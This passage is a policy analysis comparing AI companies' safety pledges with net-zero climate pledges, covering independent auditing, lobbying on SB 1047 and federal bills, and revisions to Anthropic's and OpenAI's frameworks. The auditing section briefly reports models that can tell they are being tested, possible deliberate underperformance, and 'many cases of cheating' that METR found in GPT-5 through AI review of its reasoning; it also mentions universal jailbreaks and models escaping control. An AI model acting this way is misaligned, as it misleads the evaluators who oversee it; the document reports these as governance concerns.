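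METR took no payment for the November assessment, but it accepted free tokens (computing credit for running Anthropic's models) and needs the company's permission to do another. A company that dislikes a review can therefore make the next one harder by withholding access or tokens, even if it has never paid METR. METR has piloted risk assessments with five signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon), all of which have given it access and tokens.

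The best defence of letting AI companies pay their own auditors is that companies already pay their financial auditors, and other rules limit the damage to independence. A fixed term and a right to publish would protect an AI auditor from the threat of dismissal. With accreditation, someone other than the client would judge whether the auditor is impartial. Paying auditors from a shared fund and having a body other than the company choose them would go further. METR's new right to publish without a veto shows that a company will sometimes accept such terms voluntarily. The six signatories of the White House accord have to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and each will have to settle the same points.

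Companies also have secrets that a public report would expose, such as how they guard their weights and train their models. Sharing these secrets with a checker carries some risk too. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Still, a checker can see all the evidence and publish its conclusions without publishing the evidence itself. It can also say what has been withheld and whether its conclusions depend on it. METR's November assessment did this. Readers could see how much was withheld, but they had to trust METR's judgement of the withheld material. A second checker with the same access would make readers less dependent on METR, and paragraph VII already suggests one in the company's home government. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

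Anthropic had a good case for redacting its training data, but a weaker one for telling the public only "not yet by a factor of 2". It could have added that it might be wrong about this without telling competitors how it trains a model.

The hardest objection is that if a model can tell it is being tested, an auditor can confirm every result and still learn little about how the model behaves in use. Emissions verifiers don't have this problem, because a chimney's emissions don't change when an inspector is present.

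Checkers can reduce the problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR expected it would take considerable work to keep this approach useful as models improved.

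Records of real use offer a further check, and METR gave them heavy weight in both of its reviews of Claude Opus 4.6. But they accumulate only after release, too late to inform that decision, and the public can supply none for a model that a company uses only internally. Independent checking can therefore establish much more about what a company did than about how safe its model is. This is a reason for audit reports to address the two questions separately, so that readers do not mistake a clean finding on conduct for a finding on safety.

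### Verdicts on independent checking

| What outsiders need | Seoul text | Practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, comparable public data | Partly met: paragraph VII promises transparency, with broad exceptions and no common format | Partly met by companies that publish risk reports; no common format |
| Outside check of the plan's assumptions | Not met | Partly met at Anthropic, through METR's reviews |
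| Outside check of reported facts | Not met | Partly met at Anthropic, on selected topics |
| Outside assessment of the model's risk | Partly met: external red-teaming, and outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Partly met at a handful of companies |
| Outside audit of adherence | Not met: companies need only explain who is involved, "if at all" | Not met: no full audit published |

The entries for practice describe the leading signatories. Fifteen of the 20 signatories are not METR's partners in risk assessment. Some of them may have used other evaluators, but the UN rule would require every signatory to have its reported results checked.

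## Lobbying that matches the pledge

A company can keep every promise about its own conduct while lobbying against a law that would hold its rivals to the same standard. Industry lobbying was very visible when the UN expert group began its work. Higham (2022), writing for the Grantham Research Institute, recalls that fossil fuel lobbyists had just outnumbered any other delegation at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow.

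In recommendation 6, the UN High-Level Expert Group asks companies to bring their political influence into line with their pledges, which means "lobbying for positive climate action and not lobbying against it". A company should:

- publish the names of the trade associations it belongs to
- press those associations to support climate action, and step up the pressure if they don't
- be prepared to leave an association that will not change
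- name the policies, such as a carbon price, that it needs in order to cut its emissions in line with the 1.5°C limit, and estimate how far it could cut them with those policies in place.

The group covered lobbying by trade associations because a company can praise a carbon price in its own report while paying fees to an association that lobbies against it. Under recommendation 4, the company's transition plan must also explain how its lobbying fits its targets.

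### Why lobbying belongs in a pledge

Suppose ten steelmakers each emit 100,000 tonnes a year. One pledges to halve its emissions and does so, cutting 50,000 tonnes a year. A bill would make the other nine do the same, cutting another 450,000. If the first company helps defeat the bill, it has kept its pledge but helped block a cut nine times as large as its own.

The expert group also argues that strong standards level the playing field for companies with ambitious pledges, which already pay for cuts that their rivals avoid. A company that means to keep its pledge should therefore often welcome a law that makes the pledge compulsory. If it opposes the law, it may have found a flaw in the drafting, or it may want to stay free to drop the pledge later. Outsiders can't tell which unless they know its reasons.

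This argument is stronger for AI, where one careless developer can undo the precautions of the rest. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model already depends largely on what its competitors do, so a law that bound them would remove much of the company's reason for going ahead with one.

The Seoul text does not mention lobbying, trade associations or legislation. The closest passage in AGORA's copy is the promise in paragraph V to contribute to best practice and international standards. A signatory could therefore lobby against a bill requiring safety frameworks without breaking any of the eight paragraphs.

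### A test for AI bills

The right direction for climate lobbying is fairly clear, since closing a coal plant cuts emissions whoever drafts the law. But an AI safety bill can fail to make AI safer if it covers the wrong models or gives power to an agency that lacks the staff to use it well.

Supporting a bill doesn't prove good faith. The OECD warned in 2026 that special interests can block necessary rules, but can also win excessive ones that protect established companies. For example, a large developer might welcome an audit requirement that a start-up could not afford to meet. "Support AI safety laws" would therefore be a poor way to apply recommendation 6 to AI developers.

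A narrower test is whether the company opposes a legal requirement to do what it has already promised. An outsider can apply it by comparing the promise with the clause that would make it law, then checking what changes the company asked lawmakers to make. A company that asks them to remove the duty fails. A company that objects to the drafting passes if it offers wording that would still bind it. The test doesn't apply to duties the company never promised to accept.

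A company may accept a duty but ask lawmakers to remove the means of enforcing it, which leaves the promise almost as voluntary as before. It may also ask Congress to override state laws, which is called "preemption". If those laws already require what the company has promised, asking for preemption counts as opposition unless the federal replacement is at least as strong.

### California's SB 1047

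California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Much of this overlapped with what the Seoul signatories had just promised.

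Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's part in a long post on X in December 2026. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, contains a full translation. Amodei recalls concluding early on that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that all of them detested it. He spent weeks talking to the companies, drafted alternative structures for the bill and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. The other companies still found the amended version too strict. Anthropic then published a cautiously supportive letter, and Amodei called the governor.

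This account comes from an interested party and was written two years later in reply to criticism, but Anthropic's letters from the time broadly support it. In July 2024 the company asked legislators to drop most pre-harm enforcement and rely instead on companies' liability after harm occurred. It argued that safety practice was too new for officials to prescribe. In August, after the bill was amended, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

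Anthropic passes the test on the safety protocol, because it accepted a legal duty to have one. Its request on enforcement is harder to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, where signatories promise to hold back a model whose risks they cannot contain. A lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to make a company keep that promise. Still, Anthropic had a fair argument about immature standards, and it eventually supported a bill that most of its industry wanted to stop.

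OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. A company can object to a state law without objecting to the duty it imposes, but the objection is more convincing if the company then asks Congress for the same duty.

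In June 2026, OpenAI published a federal proposal for what should replace state AI laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, found that the proposal specified preemption of those laws "far more fully" than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of it depended. Taken alone, OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the company, but less heavily than refusing to accept any legal duty would.

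California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency. According to Amodei in 凤凰网, Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, but the lawmakers behind the bill had to compromise until one other large AI company was at least neutral. Amodei does not name the company or say which provisions it wanted removed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough, but had "felt like all that was possible".

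### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico's story, which Reuters relayed in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), cited three people with knowledge of the effort. In June, Anthropic (2026) had already told the public what laws it wanted by publishing its *Advanced AI Framework*, an unusually full answer to the expert group's request that companies name the policies they need.

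Readers can therefore compare the draft with Anthropic's published position. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the draft's main terms.

| | Published framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only if the federal regime at least matches the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
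| Outside evaluators | Published standards, with licensing, ratings and random assignment as options | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the department cannot set standards for them |
| Blocking a model | A range of options, including direct agency orders, lawsuits and temporary emergency measures | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

The draft set strict requirements for that court case. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim reports that the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.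 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic passes the test on outside evaluation. Unlike the Seoul text, the draft bill would have made independent evaluations compulsory. It would also have given evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Hashim, who is otherwise scathing, thinks the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill.

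The draft does much worse on the promise to hold back a dangerous model. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and testers kept breaking its safeguards, Paragraph IV would require the company not to release it. If the company released it anyway, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, perhaps before anyone was known to have tried an attack. The company's promise would remain the main protection, and the draft would have stopped states from adding their own.

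Anthropic's draft would override state laws, but so would an early version of the rival bill, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The more telling comparison is with Anthropic's own condition that Congress should preempt state laws only in exchange for a rigorous federal regime. The draft does not meet that condition, because its regime would rely on self-certified evaluators and have no power to set standards for them.

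### Anthropic's reasons

Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted the company, which gives that last concern some basis.

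Amodei later added that an agency that has to justify itself to a court may be more rigorous than one that can block models at will, which never has to build a careful case and so may approve too much. This is a reasonable defence of using courts, but it does not justify requiring the danger to be imminent. Mowshowitz points out that under American workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. A court-based system can therefore act before it hears the full argument.

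Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption wording. In the December post, Amodei accepted responsibility, agreed that the preemption was too broad and admitted not having read the draft. Amodei now wants federal rules to be mainly a floor for state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of frontier development. These proposals go well beyond the Seoul text. The test will apply again when Anthropic supports or opposes actual clauses.

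### Would a lobbying clause silence companies?

Developers know things about their models that legislators need to hear. Amodei argues that experience of training and releasing models helps Anthropic spot perverse incentives in a bill. The OECD's recommendation on lobbying treats lobbying as legitimate political participation that helps policymakers learn about options and trade-offs. If every objection to a safety bill counted as a broken pledge, companies might keep quiet about real flaws.

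*Balancing Lobby Laws and the Right to Participation* (2025), from the civil society law group ECNL, warns that lobbying and foreign influence laws can together deter organisations from joining policy debates. It cites Slovakia's attempt in 2025 to use a draft lobbying law against civil society advocacy. But a small human rights group facing a hostile government is in a very different position from an AI company that volunteers to publish its views on a bill.

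Under a disclosure requirement, a company can publish its objection and keep lobbying. The OECD also holds that transparency helps interest groups compete on more equal terms. Recommendation 6 goes beyond disclosure, however, because "not lobbying against it" and leaving an association are real constraints. Good and bad bills are harder to tell apart in AI, so it makes more sense to require disclosure and use the test to interpret what companies disclose than to prohibit opposition.

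The disclosure would have to include the company's positions on legislation. Sustainability Reports' *Addressing global demands for more transparent lobbying* notes that official lobbying reports often don't show which policies a company supports or opposes. If an entry records only that a company lobbied on an AI bill, the company could have been trying to strengthen the bill or defeat it. An AI company could publish its amendment letters, any bill text it circulates and the positions its trade associations take, after a short delay if negotiations need privacy.

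Honest companies would benefit too. Amodei says Anthropic did most of its work against weak federal preemption in private, and helped to secure a strong law in Illinois. Without the documents, outsiders have little more than Amodei's word for both claims. They learned how far the October draft fell short of the June framework only because someone leaked the draft.

### Verdicts on lobbying

The Seoul text does not meet the criterion, because it does not address lobbying at all.

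Anthropic partly meets this criterion. It has published detailed proposals for the laws it wants and supported some binding rules, but it privately offered Congress weaker terms than it had proposed publicly. OpenAI has also published a federal proposal, which partly meets the request that companies name the policies they need, but it opposed SB 1047, which counts against it. There is no evidence in either case that the company pressed a trade association to change its position or left one that refused, and two cases are too few to grade the other 18 signatories.

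## Changing, missing or withdrawing a pledge

Even companies that mean to keep their pledges will miss some targets and discover that others were badly chosen. Companies would set easy targets if every miss counted as a broken promise, but outsiders would learn nothing from a target that a company could rewrite whenever it was about to miss it. The climate rules leave the target in place while the company explains the miss, and they limit how long the company can keep claiming to be on track.

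### Missed climate targets

Under draft ISO 14060, what a company can claim depends on how far it has got. ISO's consultation guide describes four stages:

1. Net zero aspiration. The company has started work and will set targets and develop a plan.
2. Net zero aligned transition plan. It has set targets, developed a plan and committed to carrying it out.
3. Net zero aligned progress. It is meeting its interim targets, or taking remedial action where it has missed one.
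4. Net zero achievement. It has reached net zero and commits to staying there.

Suppose a company's target allows it to emit 50,000 tonnes in 2032 and it emits 53,000. If that is a permissible overshoot, the company can enter an adjustment period of up to three years, during which it follows an action plan for returning to its pathway. It keeps its claim of progress but has to publish a statement alongside it that it is in an adjustment period. It can also pay for extra climate projects or, in specified circumstances, use carbon credits as a remedy, but it can't use the credits to claim that it met the target.

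A company can have two adjustment periods, but they can't be consecutive. It can therefore keep its claim through at most six years of adjustment. If it emitted far too much, say 90,000 tonnes, it would have to withdraw the claim. The guide doesn't specify how large an overshoot is allowed. This matters because a generous limit would let almost any company keep its claim.

The ISO rules also depend on the company admitting the overshoot, and its own staff may be the only people who check. The UN High-Level Expert Group's rules for alliances of pledgers help by calling for a public complaints process and a transparent way to remove members. Someone who finds that a company has left a factory out of its figures can then take the evidence to the alliance, which can act even if the company denies it. Removing a member also protects the others, whose pledges carry the alliance's name.

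### The Seoul clause on evolving approaches

The Seoul preamble, in AGORA's copy, lets signatories' approaches "evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. When an approach changes, companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". The word "will" makes this one of the firmer duties in the document, but it has no deadline, so a company could change its framework in January and explain the change in June.

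The clause is also broad, covering approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", including the promise in paragraph IV to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot contain. Read literally, the preamble lets a company drop even that promise if it publishes its reasons. On a narrower reading, companies may change their methods but must still achieve the three outcomes, the first of which is to manage risks effectively. The narrower reading fits the document as a whole better, but the text gives nobody the authority to decide which reading applies.

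It also gives no one the job of hearing complaints or removing a signatory. The British government added four companies to its list in February 2025, but the commitments contain no grounds for removing one. Eight of the 20 signatories still had no safety framework that December, yet they could call themselves signatories just as Anthropic or OpenAI could. Under a staged system like ISO's, they could have claimed only an aspiration.

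### Three revised frameworks

Companies have used their freedom to revise their pledges. The table compares earlier and later terms in three cases. Williams and Freund examined one of these in detail in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Limits on development and deployment according to a model's risk | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
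| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It leaves out "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Stronger safeguards become recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic will "strive to advance" |

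OpenAI's original framework (2023) tied limits to a model's level of risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists four conditions for relaxing a requirement under its clause about rivals. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and gave little further explanation. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

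OpenAI's clause on adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival could lower standards across the industry if other developers followed it too. Suppose five developers each block 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and one drops to 50%. A second could drop to 60% and argue that it was still more protective than the first and added little to the danger its rival had already created. The other three could argue the same. Each of these four could believe it had met OpenAI's conditions, yet together they would have brought the industry's standard down nearly to that of its worst member. The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is still useful, because outsiders would know when a company had relied on the clause. When OpenAI explained in September 2026 why GPT-6 Astra was safe enough to release, it relied on the model's own safeguards and not on a rival's conduct.

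The same update removed the risk of AI persuasion from the framework. OpenAI now handles that risk through other rules, such as limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. It had adopted five criteria for the dangers it tracks, including that the harm be measurable and either instantaneous or irremediable. A company can therefore narrow its pledge by dropping a risk, without lowering any threshold.

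In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal a model. ASL-3 applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that its weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round the safeguards) than through theft. It adds that few employees were capable of theft.

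That argument is reasonable but incomplete, since one stolen copy posted online would also give many people an unguarded model. The timing is a bigger problem, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in May, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to meet that standard. Its explanation doesn't seem to depend on anything it could have learned only then.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

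Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite attracted far more attention. The original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The new version dropped that requirement, and the company gave several reasons:

- If Anthropic paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
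- Tests had not given clear answers. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- The US government had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- Some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

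Anthropic could instead have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

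Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive after studying the text. They fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without copying the new risk reports. They also argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Even so, they prefer an openly weaker policy to a strict one that the company would not follow. The loss of the pause commitment concerns them less because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and because an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional.

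That clause has become looser over time. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. Since 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of protection and promised to go higher only if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Ordinary competition is a much weaker excuse than an emergency. Anthropic's defenders point out that the commitment was conditional from the beginning, but Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct that impression.

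ISO's guide has no provision allowing a company to miss a climate target because a competitor pollutes more. AI developers have a better case for such an exception, because one developer's pause may prevent little harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. But this argument supports a narrow exception better than a general one, and paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments contains neither. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed escape clauses tied to competitors' behavior in 2024, led the work on Anthropic's new policy. Anthropic's announcement of the change does not mention the Seoul commitments.

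### Telling learning from retreat

A company that has learned something and a company that wants to escape a promise will both publish a revised framework with reasons. Four questions would help an outsider tell them apart:

1. Did the company give notice before the change took effect?
2. Did it publish the old and new texts side by side?
3. Does its reason hold up without reference to a deadline or threshold that it was about to miss?
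4. Did anyone outside the company review the change first?

Advance notice of a change gives critics time to find mistakes while the company can still correct them. Thirty days would be enough for most changes. A company that wants to tighten its safeguards should be free to do so immediately, because a delay would leave people exposed for no benefit. Anthropic promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date", which allows it to give no notice. Both of its revisions in the table took effect on the day it announced them.

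A side-by-side comparison of versions matters most when a company rewrites its whole policy, because loosened clauses are then hardest to find. As of May 2026, Anthropic's list of policy versions links to marked-up comparisons for four small updates but not for the complete rewrite in February. Williams and Freund compared the versions themselves and found that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy. The policy did not explain their removal, although the Seoul commitments require reasons for a change of approach.

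The question about reasons needs the most judgement. Outsiders can ask whether the company's argument would have been just as good a year earlier. If so, they should ask why the company acted only when a limit was close. Anthropic applies a similar rule to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It will "strive to avoid" making those goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It has not made the same promise about the policy itself.

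The February rewrite shows why that matters. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" setting out the main risks from misaligned models and how it had dealt with them. On 10 February the company announced that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing. Two weeks later, before it had to declare that any model had crossed the threshold, it removed the threshold and with it the duty to write the case. The practical loss may have been small, because Anthropic had separately promised reports on whether its frontier models might sabotage its work.

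Companies often discover that a standard is unworkable only when they try to meet it, so an honest revision may well come just before a deadline. ISO's adjustment period suggests a way to handle such revisions, because it separates missing a target from changing it. An AI company could first declare that it would not meet its own standard, and then propose a new one. Outsiders would then have a record of the miss even if they agreed with the change.

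OpenAI is now revising its framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced the rewrite in August 2026, eleven days after telling Axios that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and most of the existing framework dated from 2023. A company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches a threshold deserves suspicion, but here most of the evidence points towards learning. OpenAI kept the old threshold and declared in September that Astra had crossed it. The changes it had described so far also required substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

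| Revision | Notice | Side-by-side text | Reason independent of an approaching limit | Outside review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None in the announcement | Summary of changes | Unclear, because OpenAI gave little reason | None published |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Same day | Yes | Doubtful | None published |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Same day | None listed, but a long explanation | Partly | None published |
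| OpenAI, begun August 2026 | Yes | Depends on the final text | Probably | OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations |

On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", so its last row is provisional. The lack of published outside review is the most consistent weakness, and companies could easily fix it. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, but neither counts as an independent third party. Anthropic also promises that a third party will review roughly once a year whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could also examine proposed changes.

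### Anthropic on the four ISO stages

Anthropic has published enough for an outsider to try to place it in one of ISO's four stages. It moved past the stage equivalent to a net-zero aspiration in 2023, when it published its first framework.

Whether Anthropic can call its plan "aligned" depends on the danger. For known chemical and biological weapons, it commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections whatever its rivals do, and it expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry. This is close to what ISO asks for. For automated AI research, it recommends that developers show, among other things, that even a malicious employee with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but it does not commit to meeting that standard if its rivals do not. ISO would not let a steelmaker that published a pathway consistent with 1.5°C, then adopted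 a weaker one for itself, call the weaker plan "aligned".

Anthropic's record on progress is mixed. In April 2026 it reported meeting two of its roadmap goals by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It has also disclosed misses, reporting in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Under ISO's approach, the company would have stated that it was late and returned to the three-month schedule before anyone discussed a longer one.

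The eleven-month gap in a filter, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, was more serious. ISO lets a company keep its claim during an adjustment period only if it tells the public, and Anthropic could not do that while it was unaware of the gap. A three-year adjustment period is also far too long for AI, since a company could release several generations of models in that time. A better limit would require the company to fix the problem before it releases a more capable model.

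Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, so its plan for that stage now applies. The plan includes central records of all critical AI development, and internal testing that finds more jailbreaks than all participants in its reward programme for outside testers. The policy sets no dates for finishing either, which will make progress hard to judge.

On this evidence, Anthropic could reasonably claim an aligned plan for known chemical and biological weapons, but only an aspiration for automated research. ISO's final stage has no good equivalent in AI. A company can use its emissions figure to show that it has reached net zero, though it must also stay there, while an AI developer has to make its case again with each more capable model.

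### Verdicts on changes, complaints and removal

The Seoul text partly meets the criterion for changing a pledge. Companies must publish their changes and the reasons for them, but they do not have to give notice or seek outside review. The text does not meet the criteria for missed targets, complaints or removal. It does not require a company to disclose that it has missed a target or to stop calling itself a signatory.

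Anthropic and OpenAI partly meet the first criterion. Both publish their changes with some explanation, and Anthropic keeps a public log and has disclosed several of its own misses. Only Anthropic's staff can use its complaints process, which lets them report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The board receives quarterly updates, but the company decides whether to tell the public about a confirmed breach. No outside body can investigate a complaint under the Seoul commitments, and no company risks being removed from the list of signatories.

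## Participation, and the move to law

If signatories had to meet the climate criteria to stay on the Seoul list, some might leave and other companies might never join. Net-zero pledges offer evidence on both possibilities, because several alliances of pledgers have changed their rules, lost members or closed since 2022.

### How many climate pledges pass

Net Zero Tracker, a project run by several research organisations, checks the climate targets of the world's largest listed companies against five minimum criteria. Its June 2023 review found that 929 companies on the Forbes 2000 list had a net-zero target, but only 4% of those targets (about 37) met all five criteria (Hood 2023, *Climate*). The criteria came from the Race to Zero campaign and included covering gases other than carbon dioxide, making little use of offsets and reporting progress every year. Barely a third of the targets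 included scope 3 emissions. The review described most fossil fuel companies' targets as "largely meaningless" because they left out scope 3 emissions.

Catherine McKenna, chair of the UN High-Level Expert Group, wrote in a November 2024 progress report that the number of listed companies with pledges had risen by 23%, but that 5% or fewer met the group's basic criteria. Companies mostly failed on the content of their pledges, for instance by counting only carbon dioxide or leaving out their suppliers. Almost one in three had not published a plan. Among companies that told the disclosure platform CDP they had a transition plan, 2% disclosed everything CDP uses to judge whether such a plan is credible.

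The latest figures, from Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) and Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), are somewhat better.

| Year | Companies with a net-zero target | Share meeting the minimum criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 929 | 4% |
| 2024 | 1,145 | 5% or fewer |
| 2025 | 1,245 | 7% |
| 2026 | 1,246 | 11% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2023 review counted five criteria and the 2026 review seven, and the UN group gave its 2024 figure as a share of the 2,000 largest companies, not of those with pledges. Still, the number of pledges rose by about a third between 2023 and 2026, so the criteria did not lead large numbers of companies to drop their targets.

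However, this is weak evidence that strict criteria are harmless, because a company could ignore them and keep its pledge. The number of pledges can also hold steady while the pledges themselves weaken. Net Zero Tracker found that, among the 50 largest companies, more had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024. Companies can weaken a target and keep the words "net zero" by covering fewer emissions or by calling the commitment an aspiration.

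### The insurers' alliance

Alliances are a better test, because a company that rejects their rules has to leave. Eight insurers launched the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021. By early 2023 it had nearly 30 members with about 15% of the world's premiums, according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*. Members promised to bring the emissions of the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050. In January 2023 the alliance gave them six months to set targets of their own choosing.

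Munich Re left the insurers' climate coalition on 31 March, citing "material antitrust risks". Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. In mid-May the attorneys general of 23 Republican-led US states wrote to the members, asking about their membership and threatening legal action. They argued that insurers were pushing up prices by withholding cover from oil and gas companies. Insurance Journal's *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (2023) reported that twelve of the 28 members left within three weeks. The Utah Attorney General (2023), who had led the effort, announced that the departures had followed it.

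The deadline for targets was approaching at the same time, so the timing alone does not show which mattered more. But most of the insurers that left had large businesses in the United States, where the states regulate insurers. Banks and asset managers, which answer mainly to federal regulators, received similar threats that spring and mostly stayed in their own alliances. Munich Re and Allianz also remained in a sister alliance for investors, which sets targets too. Munich Re said this alliance's members held a smaller share of their market, which made the antitrust risk "significantly lower". The French insurer Scor announced new limits on insuring oil and gas projects on the day it left, which suggests it was not trying to escape climate work.

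Pressure explains some exits better than others. Some members that left later had hardly any American business, and may have gone because the alliance was worth less to them as it shrank. Only Munich Re had given a public reason by June 2023. The alliance closed in 2024.

### The banks' alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is the most useful case because it tightened its rules and later loosened them. It began in 2021 with 43 banks and had more than 140 by 2024. In April 2024 it extended its requirements from lending to capital markets work, such as helping companies to issue bonds and shares. A year later it dropped the requirement to align with the 1.5°C limit. ESG Today's *Net Zero Banking Alliance Drops Requirement to Align Financing with 1.5°C* reports that the wording on setting a 2050 target also changed, from "shall" to "should". Even the stricter version let a bank depart from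 the rule if it explained why.

The stricter rules probably did not drive banks out, since none left in the spring of 2024. Goldman Sachs left eight months later, in December, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Trade Treasury Payments reports that the other large Wall Street banks followed within weeks, and Canada's six largest banks early in 2025. By April the alliance had lost about a tenth of its members but more than a third of its assets, which fell from $74 trillion to $47 trillion.

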